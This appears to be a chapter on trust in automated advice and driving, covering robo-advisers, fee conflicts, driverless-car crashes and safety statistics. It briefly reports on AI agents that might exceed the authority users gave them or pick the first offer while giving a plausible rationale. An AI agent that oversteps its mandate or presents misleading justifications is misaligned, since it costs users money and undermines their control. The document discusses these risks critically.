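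*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) later combined data from 146 people in the loan study with data from 96 people who had judged job applications. When the model was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a right decision by 2.83. A chart explaining the individual case multiplied them by 1.46, compared with a more general account of the model such as a rule. Starting from about 49% right decisions, these figures imply about 73% with high confidence and 59% with the chart. The analysis covers only these cases, so it shows what makes people follow good advice but doesn't test whether they can tell it from bad advice.

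When the model was wrong and had low confidence, the charts seemed to have opposite effects on different people. Those who enjoy demanding thought copied its mistakes about 24% of the time with a chart and 17% without one, while the others copied them 11% of the time with a chart and 28% without. But this result rests on 133 decisions, and the loan study included only one application of this kind. That is too little evidence to justify giving different explanations to different employees.

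The effect of a model's confidence can also depend on the type of explanation. Cau and Spano cite an earlier stock-trading experiment in which people were more likely to follow a confident but wrong model when the explanation showed similar past cases than when it showed a feature chart or a rule.

### Beliefs that outlast the advice

Explaining an AI's recommendation can change what people believe about the world as well as whether they follow the recommendation. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested this in two experiments in *Expl(AI)ned*. In one, laypeople played an investment game in which they decided whether to entrust money to another person. In the other, property professionals estimated asking prices for German apartments. Some participants had no AI help, some saw an AI's predictions, and some also saw how much each feature had contributed to a prediction.

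The explanations changed how much weight people gave to the features. They also changed people's general ideas about which features mattered, and people applied those ideas to related tasks. People were more willing to revise their beliefs when an explanation fitted what they already thought, so misconceptions could survive or even grow.

A loan officer could learn from charts in the same way. If the charts repeatedly show that a model lowers the scores of self-employed applicants, the officer may become more suspicious of self-employed people, even when not using the model. This could improve the officer's judgement if the pattern is real. If the pattern comes from biased data, removing the model will not remove the officer's bias. Studies that test only whether people follow each recommendation would miss this effect.

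### Trust in a robo-adviser after a loss

Every portfolio a robo-adviser manages will sometimes lose money, so algorithm aversion could be a serious problem if clients abandoned the program after its first bad year.

Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, found no sign of such aversion. Young adults chose whether to tie their pay to the results of a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns but had no strong preference about who earned them, and they did not lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human manager after a mistake. These results differ from those of Dietvorst's forecasting experiments, perhaps because participants were choosing between two outside managers rather than between an algorithm and themselves.

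Participants also could not separate skill from luck, which is very hard in investing. Suppose one program beats another by an average of one percentage point a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of five points. After T years, the average gap has a standard error of 5/√T points, so a one-point advantage takes about 100 years to reach twice its standard error. An investor therefore learns almost nothing about a robo-adviser's skill from a year of returns, whereas a driver can learn a fair amount about a car's braking in a month.

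Investors therefore need other grounds for trust, such as low costs, broad diversification and an adviser with no reason to favour particular products. There is some evidence that automated advice can improve diversification. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied a portfolio tool at an Indian brokerage and found that investors who had held few stocks diversified more and had less volatile portfolios after adopting it. Those already well diversified gained little and traded more.

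### Fees and conflicts of interest

Costs are much easier to predict than returns. If €10,000 earns 5% a year before costs, it will grow to about €40,200 in 30 years with a yearly fee of 0.25%, but only to about €32,400 with a fee of 1%.

Disclosing fees helps less than this difference would suggest. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010) asked people to divide $10,000 among four funds that all tracked the same US share index, so the main reason to prefer one was its cost. Most people did not choose the cheapest fund. They did better when the researchers highlighted the fees, but many still paid more than necessary, partly because they gave too much weight to past returns.

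A firm can also hide a fee in the design of a portfolio. Schwab advertised a robo-adviser without an advisory fee, but the program held part of each client's money in cash. Schwab's bank lent out the cash and kept the difference between what it earned and what it paid clients. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns for the same amount of risk, but Schwab did not tell them. In 2022, Schwab agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

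If a program keeps 10% of a portfolio in cash that earns four percentage points less than the other investments, the client loses 0.4% a year, more than the 0.25% fee in the earlier example. An explanation of why the program chose each fund would not reveal this. The client would need the total expected cost, including what the company earns from its choices.

Even clear disclosure of a conflict of interest can fail to protect the people being advised. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A company that designs an automated adviser might also feel freer to exaggerate through it after disclosing a conflict.

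In 2023, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology, instead of only disclosing them. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. US advisers still have a general duty to act in their clients' interest, including when they give advice through software.

### Agents that advise, pay and trade

A robo-adviser usually chooses from a fixed set of funds, but an AI agent built on a language model can search for and compare products, place orders and make payments. Its mistakes can therefore cost money before anyone reads its advice. A general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about pensions may also lack the registration and duties to clients that a robo-adviser has.

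Public tests of trading agents are striking but provide little evidence of skill. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help. When the contest ended about two and a half weeks later, two models had made money and four had lost money, including two that lost more than half their stake. Newer models are far more capable, but a few weeks of trading is too short a test to show whether any model deserves an investor's trust. Nof1 also published the models' written reasons for their trades, which an observer could easily mistake for evidence of a sound strategy.

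AI agents that shop for products can have biases that their users do not see. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which agents bought services from other agents. The models tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer. An agent with this bias might choose the lender that answered first instead of the one with the lowest interest rate. The borrower would see a completed application and a plausible reason for the choice, but not the offers the agent had barely considered.

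FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user intended to give them, and take so many steps that their decisions become hard to trace. An investor can reduce the second risk by setting limits that the software enforces, such as a maximum amount for each order and a list of permitted funds. Requiring the investor to approve every order offers less protection if they start approving orders without reading them.

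Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed digital records of what a user has authorised an AI agent to do. If a user allows an agent to spend up to €500 on a particular fund and it spends €800, the record can help settle who is responsible. It can't show whether the fund suited the user, or whether the agent's provider earned a commission on the sale.

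## Driver assistance and driverless cars

The standards body SAE International rates driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, driver assistance software can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car drives itself within a defined area and set of conditions, so everyone on board is a passenger.

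### Names that blur the difference

Tesla sells a Level 2 system called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and also runs driverless taxis in Austin, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), on 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service there with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A Tesla owner who hears that the company's cars drive themselves in Austin could easily conclude that their own car can too.

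A driver-assistance system's name alone can mislead drivers. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, gave about 2,000 drivers the names of five such systems without saying who made them. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", Tesla's older system, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names.

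California's motor vehicle department ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing had misled customers, and Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. In a survey reported in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 81% of respondents agreed with a ruling that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" may mislead. In an earlier survey reported by Sherwood News, 78% wanted a rule requiring Tesla's advertisements for Full Self-Driving to show people with their hands on the wheel.

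Americans are getting better at telling driver-assisted cars from driverless ones. In *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, Pavlov reports that 58% correctly defined "full automation" in a 2026 survey by the market researcher J.D. Power, up from 43% two years earlier. Their trust in automated vehicles did not change over the same period. The improvement still matters, because a driver who understands that they must supervise a Level 2 car is safer whether or not they trust it more.

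### Why supervising drivers react too late

Mode confusion means being wrong about what the automation is currently doing. When lane markings fade, many assisted cars can stop steering but continue to hold their speed. Often the only visible sign is a small icon that changes colour. A driver who misses it believes the car is still steering when neither the car nor the driver is.

Drivers also pay less attention as they get used to the system. Laboratory studies found the same complacency in people monitoring engine gauges. Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent people cars with driver assistance for a month. By the end, drivers using a system that steered were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

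Drivers need time to take over, even after a warning. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 miles per hour in non-emergency conditions. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 25. At that speed, a car covers roughly 140 metres in 4.6 seconds. People can react faster when they have to, but they may drive worse. In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given five seconds' warning took over sooner than those given seven, but drove less well.

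These experiments made the driver's task fairly easy because the car signalled when the driver needed to take over. A Level 2 car may give no warning, since the software often fails because it has not detected the hazard. The driver then has to notice the danger, realise that the car is not going to respond, and act.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate companies, published its findings in 2019.

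The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When it finally detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited another second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer.

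The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

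In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Yet Uber had given the operator a monotonous task, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and relied on her to make up for software it knew was unfinished. This fits well with Parasuraman and Riley's category of abuse, in which designers automate without due regard for the people left to do the remaining work.

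### Tesla Autopilot and the Benavides verdict

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use, and closed its investigation in April 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

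In many of these crashes, the driver had time to react and did not, which points to inattention more than to slow reflexes. The figures cannot show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less likely, because they leave out trips without a crash.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, partly because recalled cars had continued to crash.

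The best-known verdict on driver assistance arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control and kept the car from braking. He testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle, so he was both distracted and wrong about what the system would do.

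In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible for the crash and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that no car could have prevented it with the driver's foot on the accelerator. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, so the award of about $243 million stands unless an appeals court changes it.

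Tesla had said that it could not find data the car had sent it just after the crash, but an expert working for the victims' side recovered a copy from the car's computer. Without that copy, the jury would have known less about what the car had detected.

In a survey reported by Automotive Fleet, 50% of drivers said the driver should be responsible when a car crashes under the control of self-driving features, and 50% said the manufacturer. The Miami jury could divide the blame between the two. That seems right for Level 2, since the driver has agreed to supervise and the manufacturer decides how hard supervising is.

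### What driver monitoring can detect

Older systems check attention with a sensor that detects slight turns of the steering wheel. The sensor gives a rough indication of whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, but not of whether the driver is paying attention. In the 2016 crash that killed a Tesla driver in Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the NTSB found that the car had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time. IIHS later followed 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot. About half of the attention warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough.

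The drivers learned to respond to the warnings quickly, and fewer warnings escalated. But they also did more things unrelated to driving around the time of a warning, apparently because they had learned how long they could ignore the road. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings would have concluded that drivers were becoming more attentive.

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a better way to monitor attention, but it can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it. Since July 2026, all new cars in the European Union must have a system that warns distracted drivers. Manufacturers differ greatly in how they use the technology. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 partly automated systems on how well they monitored drivers and what they did when a driver failed to respond. It rated 11 poor and only one acceptable.

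In 2024, IIHS compared crash records for cars with and without partial automation and found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes, which makes these weaknesses harder to accept. The evidence is much stronger for simpler features such as automatic emergency braking, which step in briefly and otherwise leave the driving to the driver.

### What the car tells people, and when

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015) tested spoken messages on 64 people driving a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. One message described what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third combined the two. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. Drivers preferred the message that gave only the reason. The combined message led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings, probably because it gave drivers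 more to process.

The results make sense for a driver who is supervising the car. The driver can already feel the car braking, but a message about an obstacle directs attention to the road. The experiment also shows the risk of designing messages around what people like, since the safest message was not the most pleasant.

The timing of an explanation also affects trust. Du and colleagues (2019) had 32 people ride in a simulated automated car that explained its actions either beforehand or afterwards. People trusted the car more when the explanation came first. An early explanation prepares people for the car's movement. But a car can announce only what it has planned, so the sudden stops that alarm people most are the hardest to explain in advance.

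Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how people respond when a car explains its actions incorrectly. They showed 232 people simulated drives with explanations that were accurate, described the action correctly but gave the wrong reason, or got both the action and the reason wrong. Although the driving was the same in all three cases, wrong explanations made people less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their opinion of its driving, especially when the situation looked dangerous.

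A wrong explanation can be a sign that the car has misperceived something, but how reliable a sign depends on how closely the explanation is connected to the driving. The written reasons that current driving models give often have little influence on the path, so a car could drive well and explain badly, or the reverse. Passengers can also catch only the errors they can see, such as a message about a pedestrian on an empty street.

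In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) studied whether and when an in-car voice should speak. Forty-one people wearing virtual-reality headsets sat in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car while watching the road, occasionally using a phone, or watching a video. Under one policy, the voice announced every event immediately. Under the other, it announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, waited for a pause in the phone task to give a new arrival time, and left out events that passengers could see for themselves, such as a pedestrian crossing.

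| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Announces everything | Chooses when to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or stay silent | 4.95 | 4.96 |

Average trust was the same for the selective and constant voices, but people's preferences varied with how much they already trusted automated vehicles. Those with more trust tended to give the selective voice higher trust ratings than the constant one, while those who distrusted the vehicles did the opposite (a correlation of 0.72). Several participants explained that an announcement proved the car had noticed the pedestrian. People with the least confidence in the car most wanted that evidence, which they didn't get when the voice was silent. Letting passengers choose would probably serve them better than one policy for everyone. The participants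 were all 30 or younger and mostly men, so older passengers might divide differently.

Passengers who cannot see the road need spoken information more than others do. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026) played videos of a simulated ride with three levels of sound and speech to 35 people, 12 of them visually impaired. Participants trusted the car more when it announced its manoeuvres and route changes as well as giving basic safety signals. Adding landmarks and a description of the destination made little further difference.

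### Trust without evidence of safety

Most of these studies use simulators, in which nobody can get hurt. *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2026) reports eight studies with 144 participants. About 114 of them rode in an automated shuttle or car on real roads in Germany, while others watched videos or rode a bicycle. German law required a safety operator on board, so even the real rides provide little evidence of how people feel when nobody can step in.

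In the first study, 18 people rode in a shuttle with a screen that displayed its driving data, and 18 rode without the screen. The screen made the ride more enjoyable and gave people a greater sense of control, although it did not let them control anything. It had no detectable effect on trust, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate one. In a later comparison, passengers preferred a display that showed only the speed and the sensor picture to one with a map and an indicator of automated mode. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suspect that technical problems may have affected the result.

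Trust can also depend on things unrelated to driving, such as the lighting and scent inside the car. In *When the Environment Becomes the Interface*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a simulated driverless car nine times, once for each combination of lighting (blue, orange or no coloured light) and scent (mint, lavender or none). Without scent, people trusted the driving system more under blue light than under orange. Under orange light, either scent raised their trust.

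The experiment was small, and participants were asked whether they trusted the system "in this cabin environment", which may have prompted them to link their trust to the cabin. The finding is still plausible, because passengers who cannot judge the software may judge the cabin instead. A company could therefore raise trust by making the cabin more pleasant, without making its cars any safer.

### What 500 good trips prove

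Riders might hope to judge the software by its record with them. Suppose a car fails with probability p on each trip, independently of other trips. The chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves reasonably possible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 500 trips without a failure, a rider can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/500, or 0.6% a trip. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

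That would be a terrible rate for crashes. If human drivers have about three injury crashes per million miles, the risk on a five-mile trip is 1.5 in 100,000. The rider's 500 trips rule out only rates more than 400 times as high. Showing that the car was no worse than a human driver would take 200,000 trips without an injury, or more than 270 years at two trips a day. The software would also have to stay the same that whole time, but companies update it regularly.

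A rider can judge a car's quality partly from more frequent events, such as sudden braking or a wrong turn, but a smooth ride does not rule out a rare and dangerous fault. After a month without phantom braking, a rider still knows little about how the car would respond to someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in spring 2025. A fleet can gather more evidence about safety in days than one rider could in a lifetime, so riders depend on someone to count the crashes honestly and publish the result.

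### What companies report and what they withhold

In the United States, a 2021 NHTSA order, loosened in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. They must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless cars, they must also report lesser crashes monthly if property damage probably exceeded $1,000. For cars with driver assistance, they no longer have to report a crash merely because a car needed towing.

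The 30-second window matters because a system may switch itself off, or the driver may take over, just before a collision. The reports do not include how many miles the cars drove, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. A company may never learn of a crash involving driver assistance unless the car transmits data, so manufacturers with well-connected cars report more of their crashes and look worse.

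Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a crash report confidential. Through 2025, Tesla withheld the descriptions of its driverless-taxi crashes, while Waymo left most of its descriptions public. These details can change how readers interpret a crash. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one of four crash reports Tesla filed in the summer of 2026 was classified as a remote operator collision. Someone who saw only the total could have blamed the software for a crash that may have involved a person driving the car remotely.

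Waymo also publishes its mileage and a downloadable list of its crashes, so that outsiders can check its calculations. Tesla publishes the average number of miles its cars travel between crashes when driver assistance is on, and compares this with national averages. The comparison is weak because Teslas are newer than the average car and people use driver assistance more on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. The two figures can also include different kinds of crash.

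The US has no federal test of whether a driverless car drives well enough to carry passengers. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, most of which concern equipment, and NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. The government is also removing rules written for human drivers. According to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*, NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars.

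### How safe driverless cars are compared with people

The best evidence concerns Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared how often its cars crashed over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but because such crashes are rare, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%.

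The researchers worked for Waymo, and estimates of human crashes are uncertain because people do not report many minor ones. The human average also includes old cars and drunk drivers, a problem that Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed in a study of insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features. The study used claims, which reflect who was liable, rather than the same crash reports.

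Together, these studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars injured fewer people per mile than human drivers did on the same kinds of road. They do not show that other companies' cars are safe, or that Waymo's would do as well in snow.

Deaths are harder to compare. People in the US drive roughly 100 million miles for every death, so at that rate even 300 million driverless miles would produce only about three. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the reasoning behind the 3/n rule to miles and calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

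Crash rates also miss harm that does not involve a collision. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A driverless taxi that blocks an ambulance may harm the patient without hitting anyone. Averages can also hide unequal risks. For example, some pedestrian-detection programs had difficulty detecting children.

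### How Cruise lost its permit

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged the woman, trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

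Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company told reporters only that the taxi had braked hard, and it did not correct this account. In meetings with regulators, employees relied on a video to show the dragging. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of these meetings, and the employees did not mention the dragging aloud.

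California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger of the cars and misrepresentation by the company. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

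A human driver caused the first collision. Cruise could have disclosed the serious fault in how its software responded, recalled the cars and explained the repair. It later recalled 950 cars for this fault, but by then regulators had reason to doubt everything else it had told them, including its favourable crash statistics. In Onora O'Neill's terms, Cruise's lack of honesty left outsiders unable to judge its competence and reliability.

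### Public opinion in 2026

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. Among people who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. Some of that gap must exist because people who are already comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to choose to ride in them. If riding also reassures people, it does so long before they have taken enough trips to judge the risk.

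Opinion is more favourable in San Francisco, where driverless taxis are common. In a poll of 1,077 registered voters reported by Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing and 18% reacted negatively. Familiarity has not had such a clear effect elsewhere. Gallup finds that, compared with 2018, more Americans expect driverless cars to be common within five years but fewer are confident that the cars are safe. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that in 2026 more Americans were considering using Waymo, but the public's general impression of it worsened.

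YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 US adults in May, asked directly about safety:

| Which is currently safer? | Human driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| To ride with, compared with an average driver | 65% | 7% |
| To ride with, compared with driving yourself | 72% | 8% |
| To meet at a pedestrian crossing, compared with an average driver | 61% | 11% |

The remaining respondents saw no difference or were unsure. These beliefs conflict with the evidence on Waymo, although the question was about driverless cars in general and no comparable evidence exists for most other companies. In the same survey, 71% wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less.

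### Whether people demand too much of machines

Some researchers argue that the public holds driverless cars to an unreasonable standard. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) found that people in a Chinese city wanted them to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, and improving them in use, could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over several decades compared with waiting until they are nearly perfect. On this view, each year of reluctance leads to deaths that nobody attributes to the delay, because they happen in ordinary crashes.

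One reply is that "safer than the average driver" is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers. Suppose they cover 2% of all miles and account for 30% of deaths. Sober drivers then have a death rate per mile of about 71% of the average. A car 10% safer than average would be about 26% more dangerous than a sober driver, so a sober person would be right to refuse it. People who only believe they drive better than average have a weaker case, and the 72% who think they are safer than a driverless car probably include many of them.

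Another reply is that the kind of risk matters. As with a faulty diagnostic program, one software fault can affect every car in a fleet on the same day. Pedestrians such as Elaine Herzberg also bear the risk without choosing it or getting a ride in return. These are reasons to ask for a margin of safety and for proof before a fleet grows, but not to reject a car that has been shown to be much safer.

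Kalra and Groves also assume that cars will keep improving and that people will still accept them after fatal crashes. The second assumption looks doubtful after Cruise. A company that starts too early or hides a fault could delay the whole industry and lose the lives that an early start was supposed to save.

Some people have objections to driverless taxis that better crash statistics would not resolve. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* cites a survey in which 42% of Americans would refuse driverless taxis even if assured that they were 100% safe. Some of them may not believe such an assurance, which is sensible because nobody can guarantee complete safety. But others have concerns besides safety. In the YouGov survey, 59% named lost jobs for human drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions, and 49% named the lack of human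 assistance.
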